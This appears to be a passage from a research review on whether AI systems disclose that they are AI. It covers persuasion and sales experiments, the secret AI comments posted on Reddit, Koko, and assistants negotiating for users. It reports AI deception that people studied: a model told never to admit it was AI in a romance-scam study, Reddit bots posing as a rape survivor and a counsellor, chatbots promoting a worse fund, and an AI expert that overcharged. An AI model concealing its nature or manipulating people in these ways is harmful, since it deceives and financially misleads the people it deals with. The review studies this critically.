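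A label that barely changes how people respond to a message can still keep them from seeing it when they can choose the source. *People choose to receive human empathy* let participants choose between replies from decks truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Its first three studies, with 152, 196 and 195 people, used imagined situations, and a fourth used events from participants' own lives. People chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's replies higher when they had chosen the AI. Selection may explain part of the higher ratings, since people probably picked the AI most often when they expected it to do well.

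### Choosing the worse fund

Choices about policies and donations have no correct answer, so those experiments can't show whether people followed bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice in which one option was always worse. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

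If x is the amount invested per period, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 in Fund A and (x − 6) × 0.97 in Fund B. These are equal when x is about 66.7. Fund A is better for anyone who invests less than that, and Fund B is better for anyone who invests more, however the index performs. For an investment of 50 per period, the figures are 43.68 for A and 42.68 for B. For 100, they are 89.18 and 91.18.

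Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors. Some chose a fund alone, and others first chatted with an adviser randomly assigned a fund to promote. In two groups, the adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and openly presented as an AI. One of these groups also read that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Human advisers earned a commission if the investor picked their assigned fund, and investors knew that a bonus was at stake. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after advice.

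| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Everyone who used the chatbot knew it was an AI, but bad advice still cut good choices by nearly 30 points. When the researchers asked the model which fund was better without telling it which to promote, it answered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 tests.

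On average, the neutral chatbot's advice left people no better off than having none. They achieved 87.2 per cent with good advice and 34.4 per cent with bad advice, and the average of 60.8 per cent is slightly below what people achieved alone. This is expected when people readily follow an adviser but can't tell when it is right.

Advice also misled investors who could choose well without help. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7 per cent chose it unaided, perhaps because many looked for the lower percentage fee. Only about 48 per cent chose it when a chatbot promoted Fund A, and human lay advisers lowered the figure to 70.5 per cent. The other investors found the task much harder, with 28.1 per cent choosing correctly alone, and did much better when a chatbot promoted the right fund.

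People may have been easier to sway because the stakes were small. An investor who put in all 100 units and then chose the wrong fund lost about six pence on average, out of roughly £2.54. People may check more carefully when a bad choice would cost them thousands. But real fees are at least as confusing, and a loss of about 2 per cent is easy to overlook in a real account too.

The experiment shows that people who know they are talking to an AI can still be very easy to mislead. It doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because no group received the chatbot's advice labeled as coming from a human.

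Disclosing the bank's interest didn't noticeably help. When the worse fund was promoted, disclosure raised the share of good choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0, so a gain of more than about 9 points is unlikely. But the campaign chatbot lost half of its influence when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed its instructions. Their disclosure was more specific. It told readers which position the chatbot would push and that it had been told to hide its purpose, while investors learned that someone had a stake in their choice but not which fund would trigger the bonus.

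The subject may matter too. People can often think of objections to a policy, but someone who can't compare two sets of fees has little basis for questioning a confident explanation. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which disclosing sponsorship also did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling sponsored products.

### Why the label protects so little

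An AI label offers little protection against bad advice because good and bad AI advice carry the same label, and there is little evidence that the label makes people examine the content more closely.

People are poor at spotting false claims in conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Without feedback, as in the reasoning problems that people discussed with an adviser, even several wrong answers in a row may not make people rely less on the adviser's next answer.

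Disclosing AI involvement can also make correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible, according to research described by The Debrief. That research concerned credibility ratings rather than decisions. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) found that experienced technology users could still rate false medical content from an AI as highly credible.

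Information about the decision would be more useful than information about the adviser. In the fund experiment, a single line stating what each fund would pay on the investor's own amount would have shown that the advice was bad, whether it came from a chatbot or a banker.

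## What happens to trust when concealment is discovered

Experiments that conceal an AI partner usually stop measuring while participants still believe the partner is human. They can show the benefits of concealment, such as the extra cooperation that hidden bots received in the prisoner's dilemma, but not how much of the benefit remains after participants discover that the partner was an AI.

The damage to trust probably depends on how the concealment is discovered. Suppose a customer chats with "Anna" at an insurance company, and Anna is software. The company might admit this itself, late in the chat or after the sale, or a journalist or former employee might expose it. A company that admits it shows some honesty after its earlier dishonesty, whereas one that a journalist exposes would presumably have stayed silent. If Anna is part of an experiment, the researchers will explain the deception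 in a debriefing. They had nothing to sell, and the participant had agreed to take part in a study.

A customer who discovers the concealment may rely less on Anna's advice, avoid the insurer, or doubt the next agent who writes "Hi, I'm Tom", even if Tom is a real person. Doubting Anna or the insurer may be sensible, but doubting a real Tom is unfair because he deceived nobody.

### Disclosure that comes late

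The best-known evidence on timing comes from a study of sales calls, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and were about four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 per cent in relative terms. If 20 in 100 customers had bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about four would have bought from the disclosed one, compared with about five from an inexperienced worker.

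Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Many of them probably never heard the full offer, so sales may have dropped more because they were less willing to listen than because of how they judged what they heard.

Later disclosure and customers' previous experience with AI both made the drop smaller. But this doesn't show that customers minded less when they found out late, since by then they had heard more of the offer and might already have made up their minds. The purchase rate also measures only what customers did on that call, not whether they answered the next one. A company could take the result as a reason to delay disclosure until the customer has agreed to buy, but that would be too late for the information to affect the decision.

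Virginia Dignum, who leads a research group on the ethics of AI at Umeå University, told Scientific American that people should have the option to find out afterwards that they were dealing with a bot. She added that when she calls customer service with a simple question, she just wants the answer. Optional disclosure would suit both people who want to know and people who only want an answer, but it would come too late for anyone who would have refused to talk to a machine.

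Withholding an agent's identity can also hurt a company before anyone discovers the concealment. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants dealt with an agent on a food-delivery platform over two rounds. Some knew it as a chatbot, some as a ChatGPT-based agent and some as a human, while others did not know its identity. Only those who did not know behaved strategically and became less satisfied. By contrast, Dvorak and colleagues' players treated a partner of unknown identity about as well as a human. Customers with a complaint may have more reason than players in a game to wonder what the other side is hiding.

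### Exposure by someone else

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann compared admitting to the use of AI with being caught. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The experiments concern people who use AI in their own work, such as grading papers or writing advertisements, and not AI partners. Participants, who included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, trusted these people less when they admitted using AI, and least when someone else uncovered it.

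According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Hiding AI use avoids this loss if nobody finds out, but causes a larger one if somebody does.

The same ranking probably holds for companies that conceal an AI partner, because exposure reveals dishonesty in both cases, but the amount of trust lost may differ. Schilke and Reimann explain part of the penalty for admitting AI use by people's expectation that writing and thinking take human effort, and people don't expect that effort from a chatbot. The insurer also decided to conceal that Anna is an AI, while Anna only gives the advice, whereas an employee who hides AI use does both. A customer might reasonably stop believing the insurer's promises but continue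 to use Anna to look up what a policy covers.

### Ratings before and after a reveal

Very few experiments randomly assign people to learn late that their partner is an AI and then measure whether they rely on it again. Most of the closest ones have people rate a text or its author twice.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan each read four texts, such as an apology letter, a news report or a passage from a novel, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and had them rate the author again with the sentences attributed to AI highlighted. The percentages were random and fictitious. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had only corrected them. Differences in the writing therefore can't explain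 why some percentages lowered the ratings more than others.

As a text's share of AI rose, readers rated its author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and were less keen on future contact. The researchers' model appears to use a text with an average share of AI as its baseline. If so, trustworthiness fell by 4.7 points on a 36-point range for factual writing, and by 6.7 points for personal messages such as a letter to a friend in hospital. The wish for future contact, which comes closest to measuring later reliance, fell by 1.1 points on a 12-point range. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less strongly.

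Readers who learned that AI's share was 0 per cent are a useful comparison because they also rated the author twice. Some rated the author higher after learning that no AI was involved. But the author was fictitious, had never claimed to write without help and had given readers nothing to rely on, so the experiment measures the effect of a late AI label more than the effect of being deceived.

Learning the source of advice after judging it affects some judgments more than others. In *Revealing the source*, people rated answers to emotional problems without knowing whether a human or ChatGPT had written them, then rated the same answers in a later study that named the source. ChatGPT's answers originally scored higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Once people knew the source, ChatGPT's answers still scored higher for professionalism, but the human answers scored higher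 for authenticity, and practicality no longer differed significantly. No separate group rated the answers again without learning the source, so something else could have caused some of the change. Still, it makes sense that ChatGPT would lose the most ground on authenticity, because authenticity depends on who is speaking.

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers often found stories less genuine after learning that AI had produced them, although some still thought the perspectives in them were valid. Readers who learned that the stories were not AI-generated tended to trust them more.

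People can exchange messages with an AI for a week without realising what it is. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants messaged two partners for seven days, one a human and the other a language model instructed never to admit that it was an AI. Participants trusted the model more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. A few had moments of doubt, usually because it seemed to know so much. When the researchers said that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. People may notice clues but not act on them until somebody gives them a reason to. The study was designed to measure how much trust a hidden AI could win, so it can't show how much of that trust remained after the reveal.

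Researchers who conceal an AI normally have to debrief participants, which reveals the AI, but they rarely ask them anything afterwards. For example, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers trusted undisclosed AI-altered posts as much as human-written ones, but the readers were debriefed only after giving their ratings. Adding another round of advice after a debriefing would take little extra effort.

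That extra round is informative only if the experiment includes a group who know from the start that their adviser is an AI. The table gives invented weights of advice for an experiment in which the same AI advises everyone for ten rounds.

| What participants are told | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human throughout | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AI throughout | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Human, then AI after round 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

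In the last group, the weight falls by 0.20 after the reveal. Half of this drop is the ordinary label effect, delayed until the reveal, because people who always knew about the AI give its advice a weight of 0.35. The other half comes from discovering the deception. Without the middle group, a researcher would attribute the whole drop to the deception. The experimenter could also vary whether the adviser or somebody else reveals the truth, and end with advice from a human to test whether the distrust extends to human advisers.

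Debriefing results probably understate how angry deceived customers would be. When Nakano and colleagues revealed the true purpose of their study, only 3 of the 264 participants withdrew, although any of them could have done so with full pay.

### Two public cases

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the moderators later released. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked one, which was posted after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from that user's earlier posts.

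According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A draft of the findings, as described by iAfrica, reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

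The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the moderators expressed shock, asked the university for an apology and requested that the research not be published. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

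The university at first stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later told a reporter that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. By then, Reddit was considering legal action.

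Much of this anger was aimed at the researchers and their university, who operated the AI. They had also profiled people without consent and invented a rape survivor, so the reaction doesn't show how people would respond to concealment alone. No one measured whether users who had changed their minds changed them back.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65 per cent of the AI-written comments appealed to personal experience and 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research, with many doing both. A reader who learns that an AI wrote a comment can still look up the law it cites. But if the comment relied on what a trauma counsellor had seen at work, the reader now knows that the counsellor and the experience were made up. Discovery should therefore reduce reliance on arguments from personal experience much more than on arguments from outside sources, even for a reader who feels no resentment.

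The other case is Koko, an online service where volunteers send messages of support to people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, described on Twitter a trial in which GPT-3 drafted replies for the volunteers to send or edit. About 4,000 people received support this way. Morris wrote that people rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone and that response times halved. But he said that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt weird and empty. Koko soon withdrew the feature.

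Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their informed consent. Morris answered that the first posts had given the wrong impression, that the feature was optional, and that everyone knew about it while it was live. If he is right, the high ratings did not depend on full concealment, and Koko is a weaker example of revealed deception than it first seemed. Morris gave no figures for how reactions changed once people knew, so the claim that the messages stopped working is his impression, not a measured effect. The claim is consistent with the experiments on emotional support, in which an AI label cancelled most of the benefit of better wording.

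### Suspicion that falls on humans

People who know that some messages come from machines may start to suspect human-written ones too. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to judge hosts of rental accommodation by their profiles. When participants believed the profiles were a mix of human-written and AI-written, they trusted hosts less if they suspected AI had written their profiles. When they believed all the profiles had the same kind of author, this drop in trust largely disappeared. A mixture seems to make people look for signs of AI and trust hosts less when they find them.

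In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar penalty in conversation. Pairs of people chatted by text, and some could use replies suggested by an algorithm. Using these replies led partners to see people as more cooperative and friendly, but partners gave worse ratings to people they suspected of using them. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so some participants may have suspected a partner because they already disliked what that partner wrote.

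People often direct this suspicion at the wrong targets, such as the human advisers whom participants in Jones and colleagues' study mistook for AIs. If discovering one hidden AI makes a person more suspicious, that person will also suspect some honest humans.

People will even spend money to punish someone for using AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people count emojis in five pictures for a £1 bonus. Some could look up a language model's answers, which were always right. Another 491 people, a representative British sample, then received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to destroy those bonuses. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence, and they gained nothing by doing so.

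| Pictures solved with AI | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

When observed use covered all five pictures, participants spent about seven pence on average to destroy 36 pence. The median participant destroyed only 20 per cent of the bonus, so a minority of harsh punishers raised the average.

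People who reported not using AI lost slightly more than people whose records showed that they hadn't. The difference is under 2 percentage points, but it suggests that some participants doubted the claim. Those who admitted using AI for everything lost slightly less than those whose use was observed. The experiment did not let anyone stay silent, and participants never caught anyone in a lie, so it can't show the effect of being caught concealing AI use. Participants also saw claims of no use alongside many admissions, which may have made those claims look more suspicious than they would elsewhere.

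People who truthfully deny using AI may therefore struggle to be believed. In Nakano and colleagues' study, readers sometimes thought more highly of an author when the researchers vouched that no AI was involved, whereas Niszczota and Grützner's participants had only the person's own word. Assurance from a credible third party seems to help more than a denial, but few people who write an email have someone to vouch for them.

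AI partners can also affect how people treat later human partners even when people discover no deception. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a simple program labelled as either a bot or a human, then ten rounds with a real person.

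People whose first partner was labelled a bot cooperated less with the human who followed. In the second experiment, the label reduced the odds of cooperation by 26 per cent, which would lower a 60 per cent cooperation rate to about 53 per cent. Lower empathy towards the bot accounted for part of the effect. The drop was larger in the first experiment, perhaps partly because participants who had played a labelled bot were more likely to doubt that their new partner was human.

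This result complicates the case for disclosure, because the participants who cooperated more with the next human were the ones the researchers had deceived about their first partner. But the researchers debriefed them only after both games, so they still believed they had played two humans. If they had learned between the games that the first partner was an AI, they might have trusted the second partner less than any other participants did. Adding this condition would be simple, and it would directly test whether discovering the deception makes people distrust later human partners.

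### What the operator's calculation leaves out

A company deciding whether to conceal an AI can compare the immediate gain with the risk of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns £4 per customer if it discloses the AI and £10 if it conceals it. A customer who finds out takes away £40 worth of future business. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected advantage of concealment in pounds is

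6 − 40p

If the company conceals the AI, it gains £4 per customer at a 5 per cent chance of discovery, breaks even at 15 per cent, and loses £4 per customer at 25 per cent.

The calculation is misleading if the company treats each customer's discovery as a separate event, because one disclosure can reach everyone, as when a single announcement exposed all of the Zurich researchers' comments. Suppose each customer has a one in a thousand chance of noticing the AI and publicizing it to all the others. With 100 customers, the chance of exposure is about 10 per cent and concealment is still worthwhile. With 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 exposure is almost certain. Concealment stops being worthwhile at around 160 customers. Going unnoticed in a small trial is therefore poor evidence that concealment will go unnoticed in a large deployment.

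A company that has concealed its AI can limit the damage by admitting it before it is exposed. If the admission costs £10 per customer in lost business, the company should make it once the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent, because the expected loss from exposure is then more than £10. But the admission costs more than the £6 that concealment gained, so with these numbers the company would have done better to disclose at the start.

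The size of the loss is unknown. Schilke and Reimann's work suggests that trust falls more when AI use is exposed than when it is admitted, but it concerns people who use AI rather than AI partners, and it doesn't translate lost trust into lost sales. Luo and colleagues measured the gain from concealment in purchases, which is easier to estimate than the loss. A company that weighs that gain against a guess at the loss may well underestimate the loss.

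Even with accurate figures, the calculation would cover only the company's money. Suppose each customer who discovers the deception becomes warier of other businesses and of real human agents, and this costs those others £30. The combined advantage of concealment is then 6 − 70p, which is negative when the chance of discovery is above about 8.6 per cent. Between 8.6 and 15 per cent, the company profits from concealment, but by less than the others lose. If one company's exposure makes customers suspicious of a whole industry, its honest competitors lose money too.

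The £6 may not be a gain to society. If customers bought something they would sensibly have refused, some of the company's profit is their loss. If they would have rejected a useful product only because a machine was selling it, they also gain from the sale. The formula gives the same result in both cases. It also leaves out the value customers place on knowing whom they are talking to, so concealment appears harmless whenever it succeeds.

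In this example, if breaking a legal duty to disclose carried a fine of £30 for each customer who discovers the deception, the company would bear the cost to others, and its break-even point would fall from 15 to 8.6 per cent. The company would still pay no fine for deceptions that nobody discovers.

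## Assistants that act for a user towards other people

A garage quotes £600 to replace the brakes on Sam's car, and Sam asks an AI assistant to negotiate the price by message. Sam is the user and knows that the assistant is an AI. The mechanic who replies is the counterpart, the person an assistant deals with on its user's behalf, and may think that Sam is writing the messages.

Most experiments on AI advice involve one person and one adviser, but here two people rely on the same AI and know different things about it. Sam knows the assistant is an AI, so whether Sam relies on it to the right degree depends on its accuracy and on feedback. The evidence on concealment applies to the mechanic, who, like the participants in those experiments, hasn't been told that the other party is an AI.

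Sam and the mechanic also have different interests. If disclosure makes the mechanic less willing to lower the price, Sam pays more. Yet Sam, or the company that built the assistant, decides whether to tell the mechanic that it is an AI.

### One negotiation, step by step

The assistant first advises Sam, for example that £450 would be fair. Disclosure changes nothing at this step, but Sam gets too little feedback to judge the advice. If the garage settles for £500, Sam learns the price but not whether Sam could have got £450 alone, or whether the mechanic fitted cheaper parts to make up the difference. Economists call such repairs credence goods, because customers often can't judge what they needed even after paying. Sam could use the assistant for years without learning how good it is, unless its developer publishes how its results compare with those of people who negotiate for themselves.

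The assistant then writes to the garage. It can introduce itself as an AI, not say what it is, or sign as Sam. A mechanic who knows the message is from an AI can telephone Sam, keep the reply short or let the garage's own software answer. The mechanic may also feel freer to insist on the full price, as people in some experiments felt freer to exploit a machine. Since people were more generous to a machine when they knew that its earnings went to a person, the opening message should probably mention both Sam and the AI.

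If the assistant argues that another garage quoted £480, the mechanic should ask to see the quote, whether Sam or an AI wrote the message. Disclosure matters more for a claim like "I've been coming to you for years, and money is tight this month." The mechanic would take this as Sam's own word if the message came under Sam's name. A disclosed assistant would have to write that Sam has been a customer for years, and the mechanic could ask whether Sam had told it so.

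Suppose the mechanic now asks, "Am I talking to a person?" So far the assistant could conceal that it was an AI by not mentioning it, but now it has to admit it, dodge the question or lie. An honest answer still helps the mechanic if the price is being negotiated, but it comes too late to affect the decision if the mechanic has already agreed to £500.

When the two sides agree, knowing that the assistant is an AI gives the mechanic a reason to ask whether it can commit Sam to the deal. A mechanic who doesn't know will assume that Sam has agreed and may order parts that Sam then refuses to pay for. Requiring Sam to confirm the price would protect both of them from a mistake by the assistant.

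When Sam collects the car, the mechanic may mention a conversation that Sam never had. The mechanic is therefore more likely than a distant company to find out that they were talking to an AI. The consequences would fall on Sam, who needs the garage again next year.

People can also feel guilty about using an assistant to write personal messages. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), the consumer researcher Danielle Hass describes experiments in which participants felt this guilt whether or not they had used AI before. Hass attributes it to a sense of being dishonest.

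### Why hiding pays for one user but not for everyone

Suppose garages take £100 off the bill when they believe the customer is writing, and £80 off when an assistant discloses that it is an AI. If every other assistant discloses this, garages will mistake a silent one for a customer, and its user will save an extra £20. Players in Dvorak and colleagues' study may have responded to a similar incentive, since they delegated slightly more to ChatGPT when nobody could see that they were doing so.

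As more assistants hide that they are AI, garages become wary of every unlabelled message. Suppose the discount on unlabelled messages falls by £5 for each 10 percentage points of them that AI writes. When AI writes 40 per cent of them, the discount is down to £80, the same as for labelled messages, so users gain nothing by hiding their assistants. Customers who write their own messages, however, each lose £20. Most people will sometimes use an assistant and sometimes write for themselves, so over time nearly everyone loses. No single user can prevent this, because garages would be almost as wary if one more assistant disclosed that it was AI.

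A rule requiring every assistant to label its messages could prevent it. Garages could then assume that an unlabelled message came from a person, so people who wrote for themselves would get £100 again, while users of assistants would still get £80. But the better the rule worked, the more a single assistant would gain by hiding. The rule would be easier to enforce against developers than against millions of users. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a guide to a survey of 30 AI agents, most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

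The collective loss depends on the assumption that garages mind uncertainty more than AI. If they averaged the two discounts instead, the discount would fall by £2 for every 10 points rather than £5. Users would then always gain by hiding their assistant, but this would move money to them from human customers without reducing the total. The evidence is mixed. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, players treated a partner of unknown identity much like a human, which suggests the discount would barely fall, but mixing human-written and AI-written rental profiles made readers suspicious.

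Disclosure can also prevent cooperation that both sides would have wanted, which is a serious argument against a strict rule. A smaller discount only leaves more money with the garage and less with Sam, whereas a repair that never happens is a loss to society. If the work costs the garage £350 and is worth £700 to Sam, any price in between leaves both better off, and if the mechanic ignores messages from bots, they lose £350 of joint benefit. Some of the sales that disclosure prevented in Luo and colleagues' experiment may have been of this kind.

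The penalty can also affect people with a good reason to use an assistant. Scott Claessens of the University of Bristol and the artist Olivia Tai, both interviewed in the ABC News article, mention people with dyslexia and couples who don't share a native language. If mechanics respond worse to a labelled message, users who need this help are at a disadvantage.

The strength of this argument depends on whether people keep refusing good deals once they know they are dealing with an AI. In Jiang and colleagues' study, selectors overcame their reluctance within ten rounds, but a mechanic who deletes every message from a bot can't learn the way they did.

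### Agents in real roles

A large field experiment suggests that disclosing that an assistant is an AI can do little harm when the other person has a reason to stay in the conversation. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. At the start of the call, the voice agent disclosed that it was an AI and said that a human would make the hiring decision.

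Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in another 7 per cent of cases. Still, 9.73 per cent of applicants assigned to the AI received a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to be employed a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired from the AI group were no less productive.

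These applicants had applied for the job, whereas Luo and colleagues' customers were listening to a sales offer. That probably explains much of the difference in how they reacted to learning they were talking to an AI, though people had also had six more years to get used to AI. An applicant who needs work also isn't entirely free to hang up, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that applicants were content. In a survey, which is more direct evidence, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, except that they found the AI less natural, and 3.3 per cent reported gender discrimination after an AI interview compared with 6 per cent after a human one. But only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

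Of the applicants offered a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. The procedure may have raised this share, because the AI called those who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. Applicants with lower test scores chose the AI more often.

The recruiters were the users, since the AI collected information for them, and they knew who had conducted each interview. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores, but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. They could have been cautious about the AI or about any interview they hadn't conducted themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations because recruiters never reviewed a colleague's interview. It also can't show whether the firm would have gained anything by hiding the AI, because there was no group in which the AI interviewer was presented as human.

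In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) did not tell people whether their partner was an AI until after the task. They gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to write advertisements with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o that could chat, edit the text and choose pictures. By the end, 94.5 per cent of those with an AI partner had recognised it, but only 57.4 per cent of those with a human partner were right. Ju and Aral counted answers at the midpoint of the scale as "AI", which raised the first figure and lowered the second. Even so, withholding the partner's identity did very little to conceal the AI, and many people suspected that their human partner was one.

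People who recognised the AI seem to have worked with it differently, sending more messages, with more instructions and fewer pleasantries. They also left somewhat more of the writing to it, although this difference could be due to chance. Among teams with an AI, those that talked more about the task made better advertisements, whereas human pairs with more friendly talk had higher output. A person who takes an AI for a human may therefore waste effort on courtesy. But almost everyone recognised the AI, and the researchers didn't assign recognition at random, so this is weak evidence that telling people would have helped.

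A third set of experiments closely resembles the repair example. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up small markets in which experts, like mechanics, knew what their customers needed and the customers didn't. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem. The cheap treatment fixed only the small problem, but an expert could provide it and charge for the expensive one. Customers saw the experts' prices and either approached an expert or stayed out of the market. They always knew whether they faced a human or a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

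With no rules against cheating, 66 per cent of customers approached a human expert but only 44 to 50 per cent approached an AI. The AI also set different prices, so the label alone doesn't explain the gap. Customers were right to be cautious, because the AI was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings and always gave the cheap treatment while charging the high price. When experts were liable for solving the problem, about 78 per cent of customers approached the expert, whether it was a human or an AI.

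Erlei then let human experts decide whether to hand their pricing and treatment choices to the AI, and customers could see who had done so. Erlei also varied whether customers could see the AI's objective. In some markets the objective was always the expert's own profit, while in others the expert could choose it from options that included the total earnings of both sides. The table gives the results for markets without liability or other rules.

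| AI's objective | Shown to customers | Customers who approached an expert | Earnings per customer | Earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's profit | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Expert's profit | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Experts earned most when the AI worked only for them and customers couldn't see that it did. Those customers earned less on average than the 1.6 points they could have earned by staying out. The experiment used real payments, and experts gained by hiding the AI's objective rather than its identity. Once customers could see the objectives that experts had chosen, the share of experts who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who picked one that served both sides rose from 20 to 58 per cent. A mechanic would likewise learn more from knowing that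 Sam's assistant is instructed to get the lowest price by any means than from knowing that it is an AI. Such a disclosure works only if it is true. Erlei's customers could believe it because the experimenter vouched for it, but a mechanic has nobody to do the same.

Users, too, have doubts about letting an AI act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people compared three advisers they knew were AI, then considered using them in new situations, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. People chose none of the advisers 12 per cent of the time when asked which to consult, 27 per cent when asked which should draft a message, and 38 per cent when asked which should act. The consulting and acting tasks were identical, so the rise from 12 to 38 per cent reflects the greater control given to the AI, not the subject. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27 per cent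 figure is harder to compare.

That study used only hypothetical scenarios, with no real recipients. People were about as reluctant to let the AI act in personal matters (37 per cent refused) as in decisions about other people (40 per cent). They may have worried mainly about losing control, but the study didn't vary whether the recipient would know an AI was involved.

### What present systems do

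*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave this disclosure to those businesses. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose without documenting it. The survey describes the market at the end of 2025.

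Websites can try to recognise agents that browse the web from technical signals. Seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser used by a person. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so websites can verify their origin. Leon Staufer, the Index's first author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell people from legitimate agents or from bots that copy content.

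Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user. The comparison supports giving the assistant access but not letting it conceal its identity, since a secretary who phones a garage usually says whom they are calling for.

A technical signature would not help the mechanic anyway, because it reaches a web server and not the person reading the messages, who depends on what the assistant writes. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure By Design* that models should disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly. A company can leave a notice off its website, and a telephone call has no screen to show one, but behaviour trained into a model stays with it wherever it is deployed. This approach also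 allows role-play, since a companion chatbot can stay in character until the user sincerely asks whether it is an AI.

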